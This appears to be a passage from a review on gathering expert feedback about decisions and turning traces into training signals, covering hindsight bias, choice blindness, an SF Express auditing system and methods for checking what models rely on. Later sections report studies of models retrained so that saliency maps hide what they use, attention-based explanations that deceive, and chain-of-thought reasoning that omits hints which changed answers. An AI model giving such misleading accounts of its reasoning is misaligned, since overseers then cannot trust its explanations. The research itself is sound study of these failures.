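A doctor who has just admitted a patient can say within a minute which cues mattered, whereas an altered-case test of a single cue could take the same doctor 29 hours. Post-decision feedback is therefore the quickest evidence to collect about what information experts use. However, both making a decision and learning its outcome can change how a person sees the evidence.

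### Four kinds of feedback

People use the word "feedback" for four different things.

| Feedback | Evidence about used information | Evidence about relevant information |
|---|---|---|
| The expert marks which cues mattered | Direct, but open to error | Weak, because the expert may have used the wrong cues |
| A reviewer corrects the decision | Almost none | Some, if the reviewer is right |
| The expert gives a reason for overriding a system | A claim about one cue, or a few | Some, if the override was right |
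| The expert learns the outcome | None | Little from one case, much more from thousands |

A single correction shows only that the reviewer would have decided differently. If a senior colleague changes one of the doctor's admissions to "send home", the doctor may have used the wrong cue, or used the right one but set the threshold too low. A pattern of corrections is more informative. If most of the reversed admissions were of patients with kidney disease and a slightly raised blood test result, the colleague probably thinks kidney disease should change how doctors read the test.

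A doctor's reason for overriding a system's advice explains a disagreement. Suppose the system recommends sending a patient home, but the doctor admits the patient and writes "grey and sweating". This comment points to a cue that the system didn't have and that a list of important cues in the file would miss. But the doctor has no reason to mention the cues on which both agreed, and writes nothing when accepting the system's advice. These reasons are therefore a poor guide to everything the doctor uses. A busy doctor who has to choose a reason from a menu may also pick whichever comes first.

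Outcomes from thousands of patients can show which cues predict heart attacks, although treatment complicates the comparison by preventing some of the attacks. Outcomes don't show which cues the doctor used. If a patient with a 2% risk goes home and has a heart attack, that also doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

### How a verdict changes the evidence

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 54 students in Los Angeles to judge an invented libel case. A software company was suing an investor, claiming that the investor's critical message on the internet had ruined it. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

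Before hearing of the case, the students rated statements about the same issues in unrelated settings. They rated the issues again after giving a verdict. The table shows their average support for the company's position on a scale from −5 to 5.

| Verdict | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| For the company | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| For the investor | −0.20 | −1.56 |

Psychologists call this a coherence shift, in which people revise their view of the evidence until most of it supports one conclusion. Details of the case could have changed some ratings, but they can't easily explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions, since everyone read the same case. Before reading it, students who thought the internet resembled a newspaper were, if anything, slightly more likely to think it also resembled a telephone system (a correlation of 0.28). Afterwards, they were less likely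 to think so (a correlation of −0.65).

Most of the shift happened before the students gave their verdicts. Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and asked them in the meantime which way they were leaning and how they rated the six points. Their ratings had already moved, and did not move significantly further after they gave their verdicts. Stating a leaning may have amounted to a decision for some students, but six of the 30 later changed sides. Holyoak and Simon left those six out of the main analysis.

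People may also misremember what they thought at the start. In a second experiment, with 19 students, those who found for the investor gave initial ratings that averaged −0.30. Two weeks later, they recalled ratings that averaged −1.32, much closer to their verdict. The other students' recalled average was almost the same as their initial one. The difference between the groups' recalled ratings was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07), so this evidence is only suggestive.

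A shift can spread to evidence that has little to do with its cause. Simon et al. (2004) describe an experiment in which Holyoak and Simon changed one piece of information and found that students also revised their views on points barely related or unrelated to it. Similarly, a very high blood test result could make a doctor see a borderline heart tracing as abnormal. The doctor might then sincerely mark both as important, even though a normal tracing would not have changed the decision. Marks made after a decision therefore tend to include too many cues that support it and too few that oppose it.

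Later experiments support the basic finding. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports the same pattern of shifts when the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof varied, and people who changed their preferred verdict changed their view of the facts to match. Other researchers found that people revise their estimates of how well a cue predicts the answer while they forecast the weather or compare the sizes of cities. Doctors with long experience of a cue may shift less than students judging an unfamiliar dispute, but these experiments did not test that.

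### When people know the outcome

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read short descriptions of real events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some groups that one of the four had happened, usually falsely, and told one group nothing. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

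The students also rated on a seven-point scale how relevant each fact had been to the outcome. These ratings matter more here because they resemble what a researcher asks an expert for after a decision.

| Fact about the war | No outcome given | Told the British won | Told the Gurkas won |
|---|---|---|---|
| British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses | 4.28 | 5.78 | 4.11 |
| The Gurkas were only some 12,000 strong | 6.00 | 4.44 | 5.11 |

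The averages for single facts come from small groups, but the reported outcome significantly changed the pattern of relevance ratings for every event. Fischhoff told 80 other students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, but they still overestimated how well they would have predicted it.

Replications of this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.60), and two failures. Both failed studies also asked about depressive symptoms, so they may belong to the same project. Across the wider literature, the effect is real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an average *d* of 0.39 in 95 studies. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) found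 a correlation of 0.17 in 122 studies, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. The 1991 analysis covers estimates of probability, not ratings of relevance.

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that hindsight bias can depend on how familiar people are with the task, so figures from students may not apply to experts. But other researchers have found the bias in judges and psychiatrists who assessed negligence or malpractice.

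The outcome can also distort a reviewer's correction. Baron and Hershey (1988) distinguish two ways this can happen. A reviewer who learns that a patient died may criticise the decision because they now think death had been likely. Or they may accept that the risk was only 2% and still rate the decision as worse because the patient died. In either case, the correction partly reflects the death, which the doctor could not have known about when deciding.

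### Reasons for a choice the person did not make

In the experiments on faces described earlier, people explained why they preferred a photograph they had rejected. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall et al., 2005) named this effect choice blindness. According to UCF Pressbooks' *Thinking and Intelligence*, the 120 students noticed only 13% of the swaps at once and mentioned about 10% more later. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reported similar results for taste and smell. When one jam or tea was swapped for another, people detected no more than half of the swaps, even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

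Some of these people may have noticed and said nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 64 participants, who each saw eight swapped pictures. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. With colour photographs, participants reported 56% of the swaps immediately and later picked out 83% of the rest. With black-and-white faces, they reported 60% immediately but later picked out only 29% of the rest. Participants' pupils also widened when they saw a swapped picture, as pupils do in surprise, whether or not they reported the swap.

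Whether people report a swap also depends on the social situation. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable. This makes choice blindness weaker evidence that people don't know what they chose.

However, the new results offer little reassurance to researchers who collect people's reasons for their decisions. Ten participants in the photograph experiment never reported a swap, and eight of them said they had given reasons for the swapped picture. Most of the ten thought the swaps were part of the experiment. They knew which picture they had chosen but still gave reasons for the other one because someone asked. A doctor may do the same when a form requires a justification for a decision that someone recorded incorrectly.

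Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar experiment using a task that produces training data for language models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers and picked the better one. In four cases, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked and asked them to justify it. Participants raised no objection to 91% of the swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Many of the preferences were probably weak to begin with, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

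Wu also swapped labels when training reward models, which learn from people's choices to score answers. Swapping a random 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer could easily miss the damage. Swapping labels on the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls did far more harm than swapping them on the clearest 30%. The choice-blindness experiment shows that a reason's fluency is poor evidence that it matches the choice. It doesn't show how many labels are wrong in practice, because nobody normally swaps the answers.

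### When and how to ask

The researcher should ask soon after the decision, before anyone has had to defend it, as with questions about weights. But even asking immediately is too late to avoid a coherence shift. The researcher can instead ask the doctor to rate each cue on first opening it, for example on how far it favours admission, and then compare those ratings with the doctor's later marks. In the Stockholm study of cholesterol treatment, regular ratings during a case did not change doctors' decisions.

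The doctor should give feedback before learning the patient's outcome. If the doctor already knows the outcome, the researcher should record this with the feedback rather than rely on an instruction to ignore it. The same applies to reviewers, who should also decide without seeing the original decision or a system's advice. After recording their own decision, they can see the original and explain any difference.

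The researcher can give the doctor a list of named cues instead of asking "why?". The doctor can mark each cue as favouring admission, favouring sending the patient home or making no difference, and say whether a different value would have changed the decision. Including evidence against the decision makes it harder to give a one-sided account. The list can also include a few cues that the doctor never opened, according to the log. If the doctor had no other source for those cues but marks them as important, the other marks deserve less trust. A list can suggest cues the doctor would not have thought of, so a short open question should come first.

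### Learning rules from corrections at SF Express

Corrections can also show what a decision trace leaves out. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by staff of the Chinese delivery company SF Express. The company's auditors approve or reject appeals about who is liable for damaged goods, and assign each case to a category. Software recorded two expert auditors' clicks, typing, windows and browser activity, with a small screenshot around each click, producing 555 trajectories, one per case. An AI model that reads images turned 476 of them into usable records of what the auditor consulted, observed and concluded. The reasoning in these records was the model's reconstruction, not the auditors' own account.

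A language model then wrote rules from the records in a single pass. Zha and colleagues gave these rules to five language models and tested them on 111 cases.

| What the models received | Average accuracy, approve or reject |
|---|---|
| No rules | 70.3% |
| Five worked examples | 73.3% |
| Rules written in one pass | 69.2% |
| Rules after eight rounds of correction | 78.9% |

The one-pass rules were no better than no rules. The last figure is too favourable, because the team had corrected the rules using these same cases. In each round they applied the rules to 10 to 20 cases, compared the results with the auditors' decisions, and grouped the errors by whether a rule was missing, wrong or in conflict with another. They then changed the rules to fix these problems.

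The errors exposed three conventions that the one-pass rules had missed:

- The audit screen shows the current liability code, not the original one. A case marked "shared liability" may have been marked "packaging damage" until a reviewer changed it during the same audit. A rule that treated the shared code as grounds for rejection helped to cut accuracy from 90% to 70% in the fifth round. The new rule was to go by the reviewer's words, and accuracy returned to 90%.
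- The prefix "C:" in a reviewer's comment means that the reviewer is reassigning liability, which amounts to approving the appeal. No document explained this.
- Headquarters may act on an appeal without granting what the appellant asked for. An action of some kind is therefore not an approval.

All three concern what a cue means. A perfect log would show that an auditor opened the liability code, but not that the auditor knew it might have changed a few minutes earlier. Zha and colleagues argue that no one-pass method could find such rules. That claim goes further than their evidence, because they did not test interviews, and an auditor might have explained what "C:" means if asked.

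The team then turned the rules into ordinary program code and revised it over 22 days of use. The finished system did not call a language model. It approved the appeal when the evidence was inconclusive.

| Cases | Number | Approving everything | System | Share of rejections the system found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the rules | 993 | 74.6% | 79.6% | 39% |
| Collected just before the 22 days | 1,462 | 76.6% | 77.3% | 29% |
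| A recent week | 894 | 74.6% | 76.8% | 34% |

The middle row is the fairest test, because the team wrote some of the later rules in response to the recent week. In that row, the system beat automatic approval by 0.7 points, or about ten cases, which is well within the margin of error. The system was more useful than this margin suggests, since automatic approval finds no bad appeals, but it still missed about seven in ten of them. The auditors had also seen the system's advice before deciding, and Zha and colleagues acknowledge that this may have swayed the auditors towards that advice and inflated the system's accuracy by an unknown amount.

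On another 139 cases, which the team had kept out of the manual corrections, the system did worse than a language model with no rules. The first three rows below are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Approve or reject | Category | Share of rejections found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 82.7% | 36.7% | 56% |
| Rules written in one pass | 74.1% | 36.7% | 63% |
| Rules after manual correction | 77.2% | 48.0% | 90% |
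| SF Express's system | 74.1% | not reported | 28% |
| Approving everything | 77.0% | not applicable | 0% |

The one-pass rules made Opus, a strong model, worse at approving and rejecting appeals, perhaps because it followed them even where its own judgment was better. They helped a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, raising its accuracy from 50.4% to 73.2%. Correction recovered only part of what Opus had lost on the approve-or-reject decision. It clearly improved the categories and helped Opus find far more of the rejections, but Opus also rejected more good appeals.

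These results suggest that two auditors' traces, summarised once by a model, left out much of what their decisions depended on. Traces might still be useful without feedback, because turning the recordings into text may have lost information, and more auditors or a better summary might have helped. The corrections also don't establish what information the auditors used, since a shortcut could reproduce their decisions just as well. To find out whether an auditor uses the "C:" prefix, a researcher would still need cases altered to remove it.

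## How does a trace become a training signal, and how is the result checked?

The SF Express team turned its traces into written rules. Most machine-learning researchers instead use traces and feedback to change how a model learns. Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. An ordinary loss compares only the model's decision with the expert's, so when two cues always agree, a model that follows the ambulance does as well as one that follows the laboratory value. Researchers can add a term that depends on the trace or the feedback:

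total loss = decision loss + *λ* × trace loss

The number *λ* sets how much the trace counts. Some of the methods below add a trace term weighted by *λ*. Others change what the model has to predict or how much each record counts.

### Predicting what the expert will open

The simplest use of a log is to train a model to predict which cues an expert will consult. Let *s*ⱼ be 1 if the doctor opened cue *j* and 0 if not, and let *p*ⱼ be the model's predicted probability that the doctor opens it. The loss for one case is:

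−∑ⱼ [*s*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ + (1 − *s*ⱼ) log(1 − *p*ⱼ)]

Software can then display the most likely cues first, or pass only those cues to a second model that makes the decision. If the ambulance record is left out, the second model cannot rely on it directly.

*Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data* describes a display of this kind for critical care physicians preparing for their rounds. The models chose from 814 laboratory tests and 1,207 medications, among other items, and the researchers summarised each test in 35 numbers, such as its latest and highest values. *Improving information retrieval from electronic health records using dynamic and multi-collaborative filtering* describes another system, which learned from physicians' past searches in an Indiana data network. It predicts the next item from the previous one and from what similar physicians looked for with similar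 patients. Its top five suggestions included the item the physician wanted in 46.7% of test cases. Those suggestions are useful as a list of shortcuts, but a screen showing only those five items would have left out the right one more than half the time.

The method learns what experts inspect, including what they open out of habit. Its predictions can also reinforce themselves, because doctors tend to open what the screen shows them, and the next log will then match the predictions.

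A subtler failure occurs when the trace is used as an input. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only administrative data, such as the charges from the first day. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used the full record. A charge for a test shows that a clinician thought the test worth ordering, whatever the result. Similarly, a model given the list of cues a doctor opened can predict the decision because the list reflects the doctor's suspicions, so the model will be much less useful before a doctor has seen the patient.

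### Correcting for position

People click more on what they see first. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for this in search engines, using a simple model of a click:

P(click) = P(seen) × P(relevant)

A result is "relevant" here if the user judges it to be, which is a weaker standard than relevance to a good decision. The chance of being seen, *p*, depends only on the result's place in the list, and each click counts 1/*p* times. Suppose people always see the first result and see the tenth in 10% of searches. If the first gets 30 clicks in 100 searches and the tenth gets 6, the corrected counts are 30 and 60, so the tenth result is probably relevant twice as often.

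To train a new ranking, Joachims and colleagues minimise this quantity, averaged over searches:

∑ over clicked results (place in the new ranking / *p* at the old place)

A relevant result contributes to the sum only when someone sees it, which happens with probability *p*. Its expected contribution is therefore *p* × (place/*p*), which equals its place. Minimising the sum moves relevant results up the list, regardless of where they ranked before.

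The values of *p* come from a small experiment. For some searches, the engine swaps the top result with a lower one, such as the fifth. Only the position of each result changes, so any change in its click rate comes from the position. If a result gets clicks in 40% of searches at the top and 10% in fifth place, people see the fifth place a quarter as often. Joachims and colleagues ran such swaps for seven days on a live search engine for scientific articles. The position least likely to be seen was about 0.12 times as likely to be seen as the top one.

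The correction can fail when *p* is small. At *p* = 0.01, a single accidental click counts as 100, and in simulations with few clicks the corrected method did worse than ignoring position. Capping the weights helped. Overestimating small values of *p* did little harm, but underestimating them could make the ranking worse. If nobody ever sees an item, weighting clicks can't recover its relevance. People may also click on the top result because they trust the search engine, which the simple model leaves out.

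A hospital could use the same idea to correct an access log for the effects of screen layout, if it were willing to move items around for some doctors. The corrected log would better reflect what doctors want to open, but it still wouldn't show what information they use.

### Penalising sensitivity to irrelevant inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use marks that say which inputs should not matter. Let *A*ₙⱼ be 1 if someone has marked input *j* as irrelevant in case *n*, and 0 otherwise. The loss is:

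*L* = −∑ₙ∑ₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + *λ*₁ ∑ₙ∑ⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ × ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ ∑ₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + *λ*₂ ∑ᵢ *θ*ᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary decision loss, where *y*ₙₖ is 1 if the correct answer for case *n* is *k*, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability the model gives to answer *k*. The middle term penalizes the input gradient, which measures how much the model's log probabilities change when input *j* changes slightly, but only where *A*ₙⱼ is 1. The last term keeps the model's parameters *θ* small.

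The ambulance example shows why this can work even when the decisions alone cannot show which information the expert used. Suppose every past patient with a high laboratory value came by ambulance, and no other patient did. Each feature is coded as +1 (high, or came by ambulance) or −1 (otherwise). The model computes the score *w*₁ × laboratory value + *w*₂ × ambulance and admits patients whose score is positive. Because the two features are equal in every past case, only the sum *w*₁ + *w*₂ affects the model's predictions for those cases.

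| Weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) | Score, high value and ambulance | Ordinary penalty, *w*₁² + *w*₂² | Penalty on the ambulance, *w*₂² | Score, high value, came another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 4 | −2 |

All three pairs fit the past decisions equally well. An ordinary penalty on large weights favours (1, 1), which predicts neither admission nor refusal for a patient with a high value who came another way. A penalty on the second weight selects (2, 0), which predicts admission for that patient, as the doctor would decide. The gradient term of Ross and colleagues has the same effect here, because it is proportional to *w*₂² when the predictions are identical.

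Choosing *λ*₁ is harder. In the version of the example with clerical errors, the recorded laboratory value matches 90% of the doctor's decisions and ambulance arrival matches 95%. A model barred from using ambulance arrival therefore scores lower on held-back data from the same hospital, and an engineer who chose *λ*₁ by held-back accuracy would set it to zero. But where ambulance arrival is unrelated to the laboratory value, the barred model would still match 90% of decisions, while a model that relies on ambulance arrival would match only 50%. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising *λ*₁ until the decision loss and the gradient term are about the same size. In their test, a tenfold error made little difference, but a far larger value left the model no more accurate than guessing.

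The marks can come from post-decision feedback. Doctors in the Plymouth study reported more reliably on cues that made no difference than on cues they had used heavily, so their feedback suits a method that needs only the irrelevant cues marked. Only some cases need marks. In a task with small coloured images, Ross and colleagues switched the model from one rule to another by marking 50 images, 0.2% of the dataset, and including marked images in every training step. When there are no marks, they train a series of models, penalising each for sensitivity to the inputs that most influenced the earlier ones. An expert can then choose between a model that relies on the ambulance and one that relies on the blood test.

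However, the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. A network's output can be flat around both "came by ambulance" and "came another way", with a jump in between. Both gradients are then zero, even though switching from one to the other reverses the decision. The model may also start relying instead on something nobody marked, such as the paramedic's name.

The marks also don't indicate whether a feature should raise or lower the prediction. Ross and colleagues cite a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of readmission for pneumonia patients with asthma, because such patients had received better care. Asthma itself raises the risk, so marking it as irrelevant would remove the error without teaching the model the correct relationship. *Learning Credible Models* (2017) instead starts from the cues that experts consider important, and warns that a method may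 drop one of these cues because it is correlated with another.

### Matching attention to gaze or rationales

Many neural networks compute attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation. A saliency map is a score for each part of the input, usually based on how strongly the output responds to it. Researchers can train either to resemble a record of where a person looked, or a rationale, the part a person marked as the reason for a decision. If *g*ᵢ is the share of the person's gaze on part *i*, and *a*ᵢ is the model's share of attention, a common trace loss is:

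∑ᵢ *g*ᵢ log(*g*ᵢ / *a*ᵢ)

The loss is zero when the two distributions match, and large when the model gives little attention to something the person looked at for a long time. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses gaze to reduce causal confusion in imitation learning, describes an earlier method whose loss includes a similar term.

In the invented log of the chest-pain patient, the medication list was open while the doctor was on the telephone, so this loss would push the model to give the list 68% of its attention. Rationales avoid that problem, but a doctor who marks them after deciding may include evidence that seemed important only because of the decision.

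Even a perfect match between a model's attention and human gaze would not show that the model relies on what it attends to. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the ten image patches with the most attention covered 19% of human gaze before this kind of training and 51% after it. The model had learned to match the gaze, which is what the loss trained it to do. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that models can rely on words to which they give little attention. The researchers trained models to give little attention to words they were not supposed to use. Most models kept their accuracy, which they could not have done without relying on those words.

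### Training on altered cases

Training on altered cases applies the definition of reliance directly. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's probability of admission for case *x*, *x*ᵢᵣᵣ a copy with an irrelevant cue changed, and *x*ᵣₑₗ a copy with a relevant cue changed. One possible trace loss is:

(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ᵢᵣᵣ))² + max(0, *m* − |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ᵣₑₗ)|)

The squared term keeps the output fixed when the irrelevant cue changes. The other term is positive until changing the relevant cue moves the output by at least *m*, say 0.5.

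A simpler version adds the altered cases to the training data, labeled with the right decision. In the example with clerical errors, a researcher could copy all 1,000 cases, reverse the ambulance entry in each copy and keep the doctor's decision. A model that followed the ambulance entry would then match the doctor's decision in one case of every pair, or 1,000 of 2,000, while a model that followed the recorded laboratory value would match it in 1,800. The shortcut no longer helps the model, and unlike the gradient penalty, this method tests the whole change from one value to the other.

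For images, *GABRIL* describes a method by Biswas and colleagues that makes two copies of each picture, one with the irrelevant parts blurred and one with the relevant parts blurred. Training then brings the model's internal representation of the original closer to its representation of the copy that still shows the relevant parts.

The researcher has to know how the decision should change when a case is altered, and asking an expert about each altered case is expensive. The output also shouldn't change for every patient. A patient with six alarming signs should be admitted whatever the blood test shows, but the loss above would train the model to change its output anyway. Artificial changes can leave marks, such as a blur, which the model may learn to recognise instead of the missing cue. The training also doesn't stop the model from relying on a shortcut that nobody thought to alter.

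### Imitating a search, or rewarding one like it

A model can also learn to search for information itself. The best-known early example is Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, from OpenAI. They built a text-only web browser with commands such as searching, clicking a link, scrolling and quoting a passage, and collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using it to answer questions. Of these questions, 92% came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of anything. The records therefore show general research skill rather than expertise in one field. The researchers trained versions of GPT-3 to predict each command from what was on the screen:

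−∑ₜ log P(*command*ₜ | *screen*ₜ)

This is imitation learning, with *t* numbering the steps of the search.

Nakano and colleagues then collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people judged pairs of the models' answers, and trained a reward model to predict these preferences. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the same model's answers without this selection 68% of the time. Much of the quality therefore came from feedback on the answers rather than from copying the demonstrators' searches.

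Imitation copies detours along with useful steps, and a command to open a page doesn't show whether the page affected the answer. The quote command is more informative because the person chose that passage as support. More recent work has moved away from copying single clicks. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) argues that current agents can already operate a browser but lack people's knowledge of where to start, how to narrow down results and when to stop.

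Instead of copying each step, researchers can let the model search in its own way and reward the result:

reward = quality of the decision + *λ* × similarity to the expert's search

Suppose the doctor opened nine cues and the model opened twelve, six of them the same. The model found 67% of the doctor's cues, and 50% of the cues it opened were on the doctor's list. A similarity score can combine these two figures and also compare the order. If only the 67% counted, a model could score 100% by opening every cue. Even a good score doesn't show that the model used the cues it opened, because the log doesn't record use. The model can open the doctor's nine cues, earn the reward and still base its decision on the ambulance. It also loses reward whenever it finds a better route than the doctor's.

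### Testing what the trained model relies on

The most direct check is the altered-case test, which is far easier to run on a model than on an expert. A model does not remember earlier test cases unless someone supplies them, and many models give identical outputs to identical inputs. A computer can also change every cue, one at a time and in pairs, for a thousand patients. Some of these changes can still produce patients who could not exist.

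Researchers often delete inputs instead. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses two such measures from the ERASER benchmark. Comprehensiveness is usually the fall in the model's probability when the supposedly important inputs are removed. Sufficiency is the fall when only those inputs remain. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability of admission with all inputs, 30% without the blood test and heart tracing, and 85% with only those two. Comprehensiveness is 60 percentage points and sufficiency is 5, so the two cues account for most of the prediction.

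Deleting a cue from a file may make the file unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's output may then reflect that unfamiliarity. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a deletion test as valid only if the training data included such gaps. Replacing a cue with a realistic value avoids much of this problem.

Another check is to test the model where the shortcut fails. Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each picture in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures and was random in the test pictures. A network without the gradient penalty got 99.6% right in training and 55% in the test. With the penalty on the squares, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as that network's accuracy on ordinary digits. The researchers had planted the squares, so they could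 mark them perfectly, but experts' marks are rarely perfect. For the chest-pain model, the equivalent is to test it at a hospital where ambulance arrival is unrelated to the laboratory value. But someone has to suspect the shortcut to find such a hospital.

If a model improves after training on traces, the traces may not be the reason. An extra loss term can help just by making it harder for the model to memorise its training data. Researchers can check for this by training a control model on shuffled traces, where each case is paired with another case's trace. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) shows why this control is needed. Earlier methods had improved models' answers to questions about pictures by training them to use the image regions people considered important. Training with random regions improved the answers by a similar amount, even when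 the researchers chose new random regions in every round of training.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such tests were unfair to the methods. In one dataset, matching regions by location marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by content found 2.6. More than half of the objects marked as relevant were therefore irrelevant, so training on them would probably resemble training on noise. This explains why the human marks may have added little, but it doesn't support the earlier claim that they caused the improvement.

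Shuffled traces still contain whatever the traces have in common, such as a tendency to look at the centre of the screen. *GazeAct* (2026), which uses the gaze of people operating robots, therefore compares real gaze with targets that are uniform, central or produced by software that predicts what stands out. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) includes a shuffled condition and one with no gaze. If real traces give better results than all these controls, that is much stronger evidence that the content of the traces mattered.

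### Why a convincing saliency map is not proof

A saliency map that highlights a blood test may persuade a doctor that the model uses the test, even if it doesn't. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained image classifiers so that their saliency maps highlighted uninformative areas or the wrong object, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. The retraining also altered the maps for pictures outside the retraining data, and often altered other kinds of map.

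Retraining might have changed what the models used as well as what the maps highlighted, so Heo and colleagues ran a deletion test on one of the networks with 10,000 images. Removing the areas the original map highlighted harmed the original and retrained models almost equally. Removing the areas the new map highlighted did less harm than removing random areas. The retrained model was therefore still using much the same parts of the picture, and its map was wrong about which parts those were.

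Heo and colleagues worry about a developer who hides a model's use of race or sex from a regulator. The same thing could happen unintentionally when a team trains a model's saliency map to match doctors' marks, because the training can change the map without changing what information the model uses. Once trained this way, the map is no longer an independent check, so the team has to test the model by changing its inputs and observing the output.

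### Do language models' stated reasons match what moved their answers?

Language models can also explain their answers, and many write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. To test whether this reasoning reveals what influenced an answer, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in earlier work by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

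These rates depend heavily on the scoring method. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress mention of the hint in their final answers, although these are usually shorter and leave out much else. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider B and then choose it because of a sound argument. Evidence of a mismatch also comes from ordinary questions without planted hints, where *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unstated biases and illogical shortcuts.

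In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), six models answered 150 medical exam questions and named the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time. Deleting a concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time, and less often when the original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%).

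Bolla and colleagues take this as evidence that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards, but redundant clues explain it at least as well. An exam question usually contains several clues to the right answer, and a model can use all of them without needing any single one, like the doctor who admits a patient if either test is abnormal. Some of the changes may also be random. Answers changed more after a deletion when the model was inconsistent on the unaltered question (a correlation of −0.466 between consistency and change), as one would expect from chance variation. In the paper's worked example, the answer changed after the removal of "DiGeorge syndrome", a diagnosis that the case as printed never mentions. The 23.3% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of stated reasons that are true.

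In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) added information instead. When a model's stated reason for rejecting an option was that its description lacked a fact, such as a date of death, Rastogi inserted a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did (odds ratio 3.57). The difference was not significant in a second group of models, or when the first group had six options rather than four. The clearest result was that even an irrelevant sentence had more effect on the option the model had named than on one it had not mentioned.

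The most favourable evidence comes from asking whether explanations help to predict what a model does next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. Five models, some of them also among the 18, saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

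(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Morris and colleagues found that people also described their own choices better than observers did.

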